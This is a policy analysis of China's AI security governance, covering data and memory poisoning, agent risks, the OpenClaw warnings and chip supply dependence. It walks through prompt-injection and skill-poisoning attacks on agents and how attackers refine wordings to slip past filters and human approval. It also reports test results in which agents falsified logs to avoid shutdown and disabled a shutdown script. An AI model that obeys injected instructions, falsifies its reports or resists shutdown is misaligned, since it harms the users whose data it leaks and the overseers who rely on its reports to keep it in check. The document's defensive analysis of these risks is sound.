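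China's generative AI standard sets no numerical threshold for backdoor inspections. A useful one would be hard to write, because a model can pass a million tests and still respond to a trigger phrase that none of them contained. Records of where the data came from are more practical. They allow a developer who learns that a source was poisoned to find the models trained on it, though they can't reveal the trigger.

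### Poisoned documents and memories

To manipulate a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, an attacker only has to publish text that the search will pick out. In China this has become a business called generative engine optimisation (GEO), in which companies pay to have chatbots recommend their products.

China Media Project (2026) reports that state television had an industry insider demonstrate the method in March 2026. The insider made up a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing", and used GEO software bought on a Chinese shopping site to spread fake specifications and reviews. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several platforms were. The chatbots probably found the pages through web search, since developers are unlikely to have retrained them so quickly. A three-month subscription to such a service costs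 between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (US$520 to US$4,765). One provider told the broadcaster that businesses poison AI themselves while hoping their competitors won't.

Gao Yandong, a researcher at a public policy institute in Zhejiang, gave China Youth Daily a more harmful example than a fake watch, in which a drug company makes its marketing look like medical authority so that a chatbot recommends its drug to patients. He expects developers to train later models on such material too, so the manipulation would affect training data as well as search results.

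The People's Daily commentary recommends stricter screening, traceable data and software that detects anomalies, and asks users to double-check answers. Research on filters is fairly encouraging. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that distinguish planted texts from ordinary ones. Their filters brought performance on benchmark data close to that of an unpoisoned system. Commercial GEO firms would presumably adapt their texts once such filters became common.

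An AI assistant's memory can also be poisoned, and a false entry affects every later conversation. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported on an attack called MemGhost, in which a single email makes an AI assistant save a false fact about its user and hide the change. The attack combines poisoning with prompt injection. TC260 also warns of distorted, stolen and wrongly retained memories.

### Crafted inputs and leaked data

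An attacker who can't change a model or its documents can still choose its input. An image-recognition model sorts images into categories by numerical patterns, and an attacker can look for a small change that moves an image into the wrong category. Guan gives the example of specially made glasses that cause a face-recognition system to mistake one person for another. To design them, the attacker needs either some knowledge of the system or enough attempts to find a pattern that works.

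Zhang Xi described a test in which three manipulated image frames made self-driving vehicles mistake pedestrians for rubbish bags, with collisions in 92% of trials. It is unclear from Zou's account whether the frames were added to the training data or placed in the cameras' view. Adding them to the training data would be poisoning, which the developer could prevent by checking the data. If they were placed in the cameras' view, the developer would need a model that tolerates strange images or a second sensor that doesn't depend on them.

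The People's Daily commentary suggests countering poisoned data with adversarial training, in which developers create deceptive examples and teach the model to handle them. The technique is better known as a defence against crafted inputs, and it works best against the kinds of deception that the developers thought of.

In data extraction, the attacker tries to get information out of a model without changing it. TC260 warns that a model's parameters can contain sensitive information from the training data. It attributes leaks to weak protection, to information the model has not been made to "forget", and to leading questions or outright attacks. The attacker may only need to be able to ask the model questions. If a hospital trains a model on patient records and later deletes a record from its database, the model may still repeat parts of that record.

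The causes TC260 lists imply two remedies, better safeguards and the removal of sensitive information from the model. Removing that information before training is simpler. It also requires a different kind of data cleaning from the one the MSS proposed, because an accurate patient record is both good training material and a serious privacy risk.

### One problem or several

It is practical to treat deliberate poisoning and ordinary bad data together, because a developer who sees a false document can't see the writer's motive, and a misdiagnosed patient suffers the same harm in either case. Pang Wenbo, who teaches AI at a vocational university in Beijing, warned in China Youth Daily that someone labelling a CT scan could mistakenly mark a tumour as inflammation, the same false label a saboteur would apply on purpose.

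A shortage of Chinese data causes much of the ordinary contamination of training data. Zhang Xi puts the Chinese share of the world's training data at only 1.3% and says Chinese developers therefore fall back on machine translations and synthetic text. As the People's Daily commentary argues, better public datasets would reduce this problem and leave attackers fewer openings.

But an attacker, unlike a careless annotator, adapts to the defence. Cleaning that improves the average quality of the data could easily miss 250 documents that someone designed to look normal. Responsibility differs too, and Zhang himself wants criminal penalties for malicious poisoning but civil-style liability for negligence. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and allied agencies, treats poisoning as a separate risk from compromised suppliers and from data drift, in which real-world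 data gradually stops resembling the training data, according to OR Manager's *Federal agencies urge organizations to fortify AI data security across system lifecycles* (2025).

The case for counting politically unwelcome content as poisoning is much weaker. Zhang's example of malicious poisoning was that foreign models had produced separatist content about Tibet, which he calls Xizang. That output differs from Beijing's position, but this doesn't show that anyone planted the material, since websites around the world contain many views of Tibet and models are trained on them. In December 2025 the MSS similarly warned of models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives". China Media Project cites this warning in arguing that "AI poisoning" has become part of the Party's vocabulary of ideological threats.

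Propaganda can be a real form of data poisoning, however, and sources outside China also describe it that way. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) applies the term to Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda sites that, according to the analysis company NewsGuard, has influenced popular chatbots. In that case, analysts could identify the network and compare its claims with the chatbots' answers. The MSS returned to data poisoning on 21 April 2026, as Trivium China noted, and Chinese media then described the foreign threat differently. Xinhua, drawing on the ministry's material, wrote that hostile foreign forces "may" use GEO to spread political rumours. The trade outlet 数据猿 wrote that they were already doing so, a much stronger claim that would need evidence of a documented campaign.

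Developers have to apply these categories in practice. Jiang Cheng, who has labelled data for ten years, told China Youth Daily that foreign models sometimes gave "ambiguous" answers on ethnic issues. His team therefore looks for official sources, checks samples by hand, and uses a model to score the rest on grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy. Scoring values separately at least makes the political judgement visible. With a single combined score, an accurate report that criticised the government could fail the same filter as a fake medical article.

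Enforcement also combines the categories. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began a campaign against abuses of AI, including data poisoning. It reported that by July it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million pieces of illegal content, but these totals also cover unregistered models and missing labels on AI-generated content. The CAC also had nine open-source datasets taken offline. It didn't say what was wrong with them, so outsiders can't tell whether they contained hidden triggers, careless errors or forbidden opinions. To guard against deliberate manipulation, DeepSeek added software that detects anomalies while it collects and prepares data.

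## AI agents with access to real systems

People normally read a chatbot's answer before anything happens, but an agent can act on a mistake directly, for example by making a payment or deleting a file. An agent with a shopping account could have ordered the invented Apollo-9 smartwatch before the shopper looked it up. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, told a security conference in 2026 that the risk had grown from "technical failure" to "loss of control over decisions", according to the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026). He also warned that agents weaken identity-based security checks. An agent often works through its user's account, so a bank may mistake an attacker steering the agent for the legitimate customer.

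An AI agent that gives safe answers may still take unsafe actions. According to AI Safety in China, the agents that CAICT tested on users' devices in early 2026 rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse malicious tasks.

### The four agent risks in Framework 3.0

TC260 begins with identity and permissions. An attacker may steal an agent's credentials or impersonate it, or its owner may have given it more access than the job needs. In each case the agent can reach tools and data it should not.

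The second source of risk is an agent's reasoning and planning. The agent may misunderstand what its user wants, drift from the task, or adopt a goal planted by an attacker. It can also do harm by pursuing the right goal too aggressively. Researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in dilemmas where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved at rates above 65%, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some agents falsified logs when they expected to be shut down. Stronger reasoning made the misbehaviour more open but didn't reduce it. The researchers designed the dilemmas to elicit misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary office work is presumably much lower.

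The third group covers the tools an agent calls. An attacker can hijack a tool, poison it or contaminate the answers it returns. Many agents also load "skills", small packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish. According to the same newsletter, researchers testing an attack called SkillJect hid malicious code in a skill's helper scripts and mentioned it in the documentation as if it were harmless. This worked 95% of the time, compared with 11% for blunt instructions.

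Memory is the last of the four. The previous section covered false entries, but theft is also a risk, because someone who copies an agent's memory may get months of information about a user's affairs at once.

TC260 had published a 90-page study of agents in the spring, which described 11 threats and countermeasures for each. It grouped the threats by agent function (perception, planning, memory and action). Framework 3.0 has a heading for identity and permissions instead of one for perception, which makes sense because permissions determine how much damage any other failure can do. The study dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, but it also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The framework's appendix on managing agent risk is nine pages long in Chinese, longer than the appendices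 on grading and trustworthy AI combined.

### A hidden instruction reaches an office agent

Suppose an employee asks an agent to compare three suppliers. One supplier's web page contains text, hidden from human visitors, with instructions for any AI system that reads it to send the employer's customer list to an outside address. Xinhuanet, CAICT and others wrote a security guide for AI assistants. Xinhuanet's 2026 report on the guide describes safeguards for each stage of an agent's work, several of which could stop this theft.

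The first is a filter on what the agent reads. It may detect and remove the hidden text, but it can't delete every instruction, because ordinary web pages contain many, such as "call this number to order".

If the malicious text gets through, the agent plans to send the customer list. A check at this stage would determine whether sending the list is part of comparing suppliers. The same model shouldn't perform this check, since it has just read the malicious text. A separate monitor that sees only the employee's request and the proposed action is harder to mislead.

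The next safeguard is a gateway between the agent and its tools. An agent comparing suppliers needs only a browser and a blank document. If the gateway gives it no access to the customer database or outgoing email, the theft fails even if the agent has been fooled. This is probably the most dependable safeguard, because it doesn't depend on software recognising a trick.

However, many companies will want an agent that can also send email. The guide therefore calls for a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can access, and for human review of high-risk operations. An employee who sees the customer list attached to a message for a stranger should refuse to approve it. But if the agent writes the approval request itself, it may describe the attachment as "data for the supplier", and a busy employee may approve it.

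Isolating memory between sessions keeps the instruction from carrying over to the next day. Logs let the company find the page responsible. A cut-off lets it stop the agent and cancel its credentials, but none of these measures recovers the customer list.

If three safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed. In practice the failures are connected, because an attacker with a copy of the same agent can try different wordings until one passes the filter and sounds harmless to the person approving it.

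Parts of the guide also serve the interests of its publisher, Xinhuanet. The guide recommends "authoritative" knowledge bases as protection against polluted information, and gives material from Xinhuanet's own news agency as an example. Such sources might reduce false answers, but they wouldn't help in this case, because the agent has to read the supplier's page to do its job.

Stealing data through an AI agent requires three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. OpenClaw had all three, a combination one researcher called a "lethal trifecta", according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

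### What OpenClaw did and how it spread

Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber response team, the agent appeared in November 2025 as ClawdBot, was renamed Moltbot after a conflict over the name of Anthropic's Claude, and then became OpenClaw. Users send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it clears their inboxes, books restaurants and checks users in for flights. It uses a large language model for reasoning, and gets access to local files and outside services, and permission to install extensions, so that it can carry out these tasks.

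*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that visible OpenClaw installations worldwide rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of January 2026. Cruz counted more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. In China, Tencent, Alibaba and newer AI companies offered their own versions with one-click installation. MiniMax launched its version, MaxClaw, in late February, and by mid-March the company's shares had risen nearly 640% since their listing two months earlier.

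### The Chinese warnings

The industry ministry's vulnerability database had flagged "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw on 5 February. CNCERT's broader alert of 10 March called the default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that an attacker who found a way in could easily take full control of the system, according to China Daily (2026). CNCERT also warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent reveal the keys stored on a user's device, and it raised concerns about malicious plugins, known software flaws and misunderstood orders. 上海建桥学院's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice from a college in Shanghai, explains that the agent could delete emails or important business data if it misunderstands an order. The college also warned against paying people to install the program, since they could use their access to steal from the user.

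Three days after CNCERT's alert, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security that issues cybersecurity notices reported more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations on the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China, according to the Chinese website of Global Times. It said 85% of installations were exposed to the public internet and attributed this to default settings that accepted connections from any address and required no login for remote access. Of 82 recently disclosed flaws, it rated 12 as critical and 21 as high-risk. It also reported malicious code in 336 of 3,016 skills on ClawHub, the program's skill exchange. It gave this share as 10.8%, although the correct figure for those numbers is 11.1%.

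The installation counts are hard to compare. The Shanghai college cites monitoring data for more than 340,000 exposed installations worldwide, which may include inactive ones. China's share of the 200,000 is about one in nine, but scans miss programs behind a home router or company firewall, so the true number of Chinese users was probably much higher. None of these figures measures break-ins, but they do support CNCERT's main point about the default settings, and Cruz independently found it "remarkably easy" to expose an installation by accident.

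The same centre had given a similar warning a year earlier, in March 2025, about Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computers. Many Chinese organisations were installing DeepSeek's open-weight models at the time. Ollama did not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach an exposed server could use the model, copy it or consume the owner's computing power. An exposed agent is more dangerous because it can also give strangers access to the owner's files and accounts.

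On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association issued practical recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). TC260 drafted a practice guide covering steps from installation to removal. In its checklist *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院大学) told users to require a login, run the agent under an account with few privileges and keep confidential research away from it. In April the national computer virus centre warned that malicious skill packages could silently install trojans, according to MLex's *China flags 'OpenClaw' skill packages over malware risk* (2026).

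### Limits on state bodies and banks

In early March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. According to the Bloomberg report in ThePrint, several had to report existing installations to their superiors for checking and possible removal. Some employees of state banks and agencies were not allowed to install it even on personal phones that used the office network. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

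Other notices only required approval before use, so the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* overstates the policy as a whole. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and two state bodies it contacted did not immediately reply. Its account fits the public warnings, including a separate one from the central bank about AI in finance.

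The notices reached employees while cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to start-ups that built on OpenClaw.

### The government's opinions and the new standards

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint "implementation opinions" on agents. The most useful part for security divides decisions into those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make by itself, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The user keeps the final say and the right to know what the agent does. The agencies did not assign particular actions to the three groups, so it is unclear whether an agent may, for instance, pay a small bill without asking.

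Supervision depends on where an agent is used. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and other regulators decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the ministries rely mainly on self-assessment and platforms' own rules. This could leave a gap in supervision, since office agents can also hold sensitive data, such as the customer list in the example above.

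Several more detailed documents followed.

| 2026 | Document | Main bodies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Seven national standards on connecting agents | Industry ministry, standards committee | Guidance |
| July | Basic security requirements for agent applications | CAC; drafting led by China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and CNCERT | Mandatory once issued |
| October | Industry standards on tool connections and agent interfaces | Industry ministry | Planned |
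| November | Self-discipline pact on agents | CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and others | Voluntary |

The June standards give agents identity codes and common rules for finding each other, exchanging messages and calling tools, according to the business news outlet Yicai. An identity code helps investigators work out which agent did something, but it doesn't show whether someone had hijacked the agent. An official of the electronics standards institute acknowledged to Xinhua in July that standards for auditing agents are still missing.

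The mandatory standard matters most for companies, because it is meant to give regulators a legal basis for market access and testing. The trade newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026) calls it the world's first mandatory standard on agent security. It covers products offered to the public, so an agent a power company builds for its own control room would probably fall outside it. China Mobile, one of the lead drafters, is also promoting its approach abroad. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, by China Mobile engineers Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), proposes 55 measures of agent security to an international internet standards body.

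TC260's study had proposed eight further standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first on its list is a general security framework, and the others include standards for testing, cooperation between agents and the classification of uses. The industry ministry's October plan covers the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, according to the financial news service 雷达财经 (2026). 科技日报 reported that 20 organisations promised in the November pact to monitor agents, cut them off when they behave abnormally, and try to ensure that plugins and skills come from reliable sources.

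This work began before OpenClaw, which accelerated it. China's software industry association issued a standard on the security of agents' actions in October 2025, a month before the program appeared, and 13 Chinese companies signed safety commitments on agents in early February.

### Advice from Western governments

Much of the Western advice is the same. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* tells government bodies to clarify who may decide and who is accountable before they deploy an agent. It also recommends clear limits on what an agent remembers, how long it keeps that information and where it came from. The advice on decisions and accountability resembles the three kinds of decision in the Chinese opinions, and the limits on memory address TC260's concerns about it.

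Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage a misled model can do. This supports ranking restricted permissions above filters, as in the office example. CNCERT's advice to control network access and plugin sources follows the same logic.

Singapore's guidance is a useful comparison because it is more specific about what to assess. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), an organisation should limit the tools and systems an agent can reach and its freedom to act without a person. Before deployment, the organisation should also check whether the agent's actions can be reversed. By that test, drafting an email is safer than sending one, even if both use the same account. Singapore published an updated version of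 the guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), twelve days after the Chinese opinions.

The Chinese documents differ most in their political and industrial aims. For government use, the guide by Xinhuanet and CAICT calls for an ideological review of the agent's output as well as human checks. The May opinions also promote compatibility with open-source chips and domestic operating systems. The advice on decision rights and memory covers neither subject.

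### Promoting agents and warning against them

The Chinese government wants more than 70% adoption of agents and similar AI applications by 2027, a target that the Cyberspace Administration of China repeated in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). In the same answer, an official blamed agents' autonomy and high permissions for privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The opinions name 19 priority areas for agents, including energy, government services and banking, according to the University of Hong Kong's data protection office. Two months earlier, banks and government agencies were among the recipients of the notices about OpenClaw.

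These positions needn't contradict each other. A bank can reasonably forbid staff to install an insecure program and still buy an agent that it has tested. In March, Beijing objected to a particular product with weak default settings, and its later documents describe what a safer one would need. But many domestic alternatives were adaptations of OpenClaw, so a Chinese brand name alone did not guarantee that the flaws had been fixed.

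Timing is the greater difficulty. Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and officials approved drafting of the mandatory standard only in July 2026, aiming to adopt it the next year. According to the same analysis, many Chinese experts are relaxed about this because people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. But these limits work only if someone sets them, and thousands of OpenClaw users had not set a password. Shutting an agent down may not work either, since TC260's examples include models that disabled a shutdown script.

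Local governments add to the pressure to move quickly. In October 2026 Beijing's city authorities announced ten measures to promote agents, with up to 30 million yuan for eligible projects in areas such as computing and software upgrades, according to a 科技日报 report on Xinhua's website. They also promised shared facilities for security tests and said they would "explore" graded supervision. One official wanted support for models that keep learning and evolve by themselves. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, sees this as a problem for regulators, because an agent that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did when it passed its test. He therefore recommends auditing agents while they work, as well as checking them beforehand and tracing their actions afterwards.

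## Dependence on foreign chips, software and AI services

Chinese officials regard dependence on foreign technology as a security weakness in itself, because the supplier, or the government that regulates it, can cut off deliveries, updates or access. Either can also use the product to spy on the customer or sabotage its systems. A Chinese bank may depend on an American company for the chips that run an agent even if the bank tests the agent, limits its permissions and audits its work.

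The argument predates modern chatbots. In 2018, soon after the United States sanctioned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, Xi Jinping warned senior scientists that China could not count on buying or begging for key technologies such as chips, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026).

Framework 3.0 covers supply cut-offs and backdoors in the same group of risks, along with technical flaws. In one entry, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and export controls. Two other entries mention backdoors, one on chips and computing networks and the other on components such as development frameworks, code libraries and the plugins that agents call. Neither of these two entries distinguishes foreign products from Chinese ones.

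Buyers can't easily guard against both dangers, because stocking up on foreign chips in case of an embargo means relying on chips that may contain backdoors.

### Cutting off supplies

How soon a cut-off causes harm depends on the product. A company that uses a model over the internet loses it as soon as the provider closes the account. Installed software keeps running, but without updates it becomes less safe each time someone discovers a new flaw. A chip can work for years after an export ban, unless someone can disable it remotely.

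The United States has required licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China since 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Since 2025, both governments have repeatedly changed their policies on two chips made by the American company Nvidia, the H20 and the more powerful H200.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bans sales of the H20 | – |
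| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Summons Nvidia over alleged backdoors |
| August 2025 | – | Discourages companies from using the H20 |
| December 2025 | Announces H200 sales to approved customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government | – |
| January 2026 | Starts to review H200 licences case by case | – |
| August 2026 | – | Admits the first H200s, also case by case |
| November 2026 | Issues new export rules | – |

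On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, where it had sold US$2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the new US rules had come out the day before. A Chinese company that had planned a data centre around the H200 in August could no longer count on getting the chips.

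Access to AI services can end even faster. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic doesn't officially support users in mainland China, so the order affected users in allied countries more. But it showed that a single government directive can cut off foreign users, even those in friendly countries.

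The risk of a cut-off is well established, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described dependence as the aim of selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. He said the administration had allowed the sales again so that China would stay "addicted" to US technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

### The H20 and the alleged backdoor

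The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington lifted its ban, and demanded that it explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement as saying that Nvidia's chips had "been exposed for having serious security issues". The official English version, as given in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), is more cautious and says they "have been alleged to pose" such risks.

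The regulator gave two grounds: US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. Its statement identified no faulty component in the H20 and described no test of the chip.

Ten days earlier, the MSS had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices or software and use them to turn on microphones or collect data. It suggested that people in key confidential positions use domestic chips and operating systems, and advised users to install updates and watch for abnormal network traffic.

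Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before they are exported, according to the text published by the House Select Committee on China. A draft from mid-July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted on-site audits or periodic certifications as well as a technical method based on "pings".

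In a ping check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because either distance or network congestion could cause the delay. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near Singapore, for example, but can't prove that it is in China.

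Such a check would only confirm a chip's approximate region, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. It doesn't let anyone read the chip's data or turn it off. But Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Such a rule could let the United States disable hardware that a customer had already bought. The CAC's fear of remote shutdown therefore had a basis in American politics, though the proposal was about future chips.

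Nvidia denied the allegation at once. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* distinguishes optional software that a customer controls from a kill switch hard-wired into a chip, and compares the kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also recalls the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that had built-in access for officials. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. This is a good argument against building backdoors, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia's chips have none. Nvidia had sales to protect, and outsiders can hardly rule out a hidden function in a chip with billions of transistors.

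Later evidence supports the CAC on the narrower point that tracking was feasible. By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate in December 2026 that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a tool to help detect smuggling (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). This evidence does not show that the H20s sold in 2025 contained a secret function.

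American agencies have also reportedly interfered with hardware on its way to China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments* describes trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. The trackers would reveal where a server went, but not what its chips were computing.

The summons carried no penalty, and Geopolitechs expected the laws cited by the CAC to limit any fine on a company to 500,000 yuan (about US$70,000). A formal review would have been much worse. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in 2023 after less than two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. The authorities dealt with Nvidia less formally. By mid-August 2025 they had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's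 *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

### Relay services for foreign models

In June 2026 the MSS warned about relay services, which resell access to many domestic and foreign models through one interface. Chinese developers use them because they are convenient and cheap, and because Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially serve mainland China. American models are also better at writing code. At the time, American models held the top six places in a coding index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Leaks and backdoors*, a South China Morning Post report published in The Star.

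A developer with a direct account has an encrypted connection to the provider that nobody in between can read. A relay replaces this with two connections, one from the developer to the relay and another from the relay to the provider. The relay decrypts each request to forward it under its own account, so its operator can read any source code, customer records or passwords in the text.

The relay's operator can also change the answer. Suppose a developer pays for Claude, Anthropic's model, and asks for a login page. The operator could send the request to a cheaper model and keep the difference, or add a line to the code that installs a program from the operator's own server. A careful developer might spot the line, but a coding agent might run it. The operator wouldn't need to disguise the instruction, as attackers do in prompt injection, because the agent normally takes commands from its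 model.

The ministry said that some platforms stored user data without adequate encryption, that some operators could swap premium models for cheaper ones, and that some relays contained backdoors that could be used to steal accounts or monitor developers' devices. The risks that an operator will read user data or substitute models follow from how a relay works. The ministry's claims about actual misconduct are harder to assess because The Star's report includes no named platform, technical test or number of victims. The ministry acknowledged that some operators are legitimate.

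The US access bans help create this market, because a developer with an official account would have to trust only the provider. Providers could digitally sign their answers so that users could detect changes, but they have little reason to do this for customers they don't serve. Relays also make a cut-off more likely, since a provider that discovers a relay can close its accounts and disconnect all the relay's customers at once.

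The spy in this case could easily be a Chinese middleman rather than a foreign supplier. The MSS advised developers to choose authorised platforms, and to do so many would probably have to switch to Chinese models. That would end their dependence on American companies, but a badly run domestic platform could leak the same source code.

### American and Israeli security software

In January 2026 news agencies reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. Lee (2026) reports in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* that a directive seen by Bloomberg ordered organisations to look for such products and replace them with domestic ones by the end of June. The directive warned that the software could send sensitive data abroad and accused the firms of ties to intelligence agencies, without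 giving evidence. A securities regulator's notice dated 19 December 2025 said "recent work" had found security issues in Palo Alto Networks products but did not explain them.

The technical concern is reasonable because security software inspects files and network traffic, often with more access than any other program on a computer. The Star's *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026) adds that cybersecurity firms often employ former intelligence officers and work closely with their national defence establishments. The United States reached a similar conclusion about the Russian company Kaspersky, whose software it removed from government networks in 2017 and banned from sale nationwide in 2024.

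The choice of firms is less convincing. The two news reports name 16 companies or brands. Four of them, Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Claroty, said they sold nothing in China, and McAfee said it made products for consumers. A list based on tests of software in Chinese networks would hardly have included so many irrelevant companies. Palo Alto Networks and Check Point had recently published reports alleging Chinese hacking, so retaliation is another possible motive, although neither news report confirms this.

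The order could also have temporarily weakened defences. A company that replaces its firewall and monitoring software within six months has to rebuild its rules and retrain its staff, and mistakes during the change can leave openings for attackers. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg established how many companies received the instructions or how many complied.

### Security or industrial policy

One way to separate security from industrial policy is to ask whether a measure would still make sense if no Chinese company could profit from it. The ministry's advice on key confidential positions passes this test, because a government office has good reason to avoid hardware that another state might control. The order on security software passes only partly, because it covers products with deep access to networks but also creates business for Chinese vendors such as 360, which helps write national standards.

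The import rules for the H200 look more like industrial policy. In August 2026 China admitted the first of these chips for ByteDance and Tencent, but each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Keeping the chips abroad reduces the risk to mainland networks, but it also makes them easier for Washington to cut off and leaves more of the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers.

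Domestic chips would eventually reduce the danger of an embargo, but they would still have ordinary flaws, and the transition to them creates new problems. TC260 warns that security problems can spread between different kinds of computing resources, which is a particular concern for a data centre that combines old Nvidia chips with new Huawei ones. Huawei's chips were also about two generations behind the leading foreign ones in July 2026, according to industry sources Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai. Chinese companies therefore still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, accessed through partners abroad.

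### American reasons and the Chinese reply

The US government argues that advanced computing power has military uses and that it should deny this power to adversaries. Foster fears that China's armed forces could use large numbers of smuggled chips to design weapons. Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Supporters of export controls cite a congressional projection that China won't make a chip equal to the H200 until 2028, and argue that even an imperfect ban would therefore delay China's access to such chips.

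The American concern about access to AI models is that they will be misused or copied. The White House warned in April 2026 that Chinese entities were using networks of intermediary accounts to access advanced US systems on a large scale. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product.

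Several people at the Shanghai conference said that the chip controls make AI less safe, because a developer short of computing power will do less testing. Graylin accepts that the controls have real drawbacks, but he found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. If these developers had more chips, they might well use most of them to train larger models.

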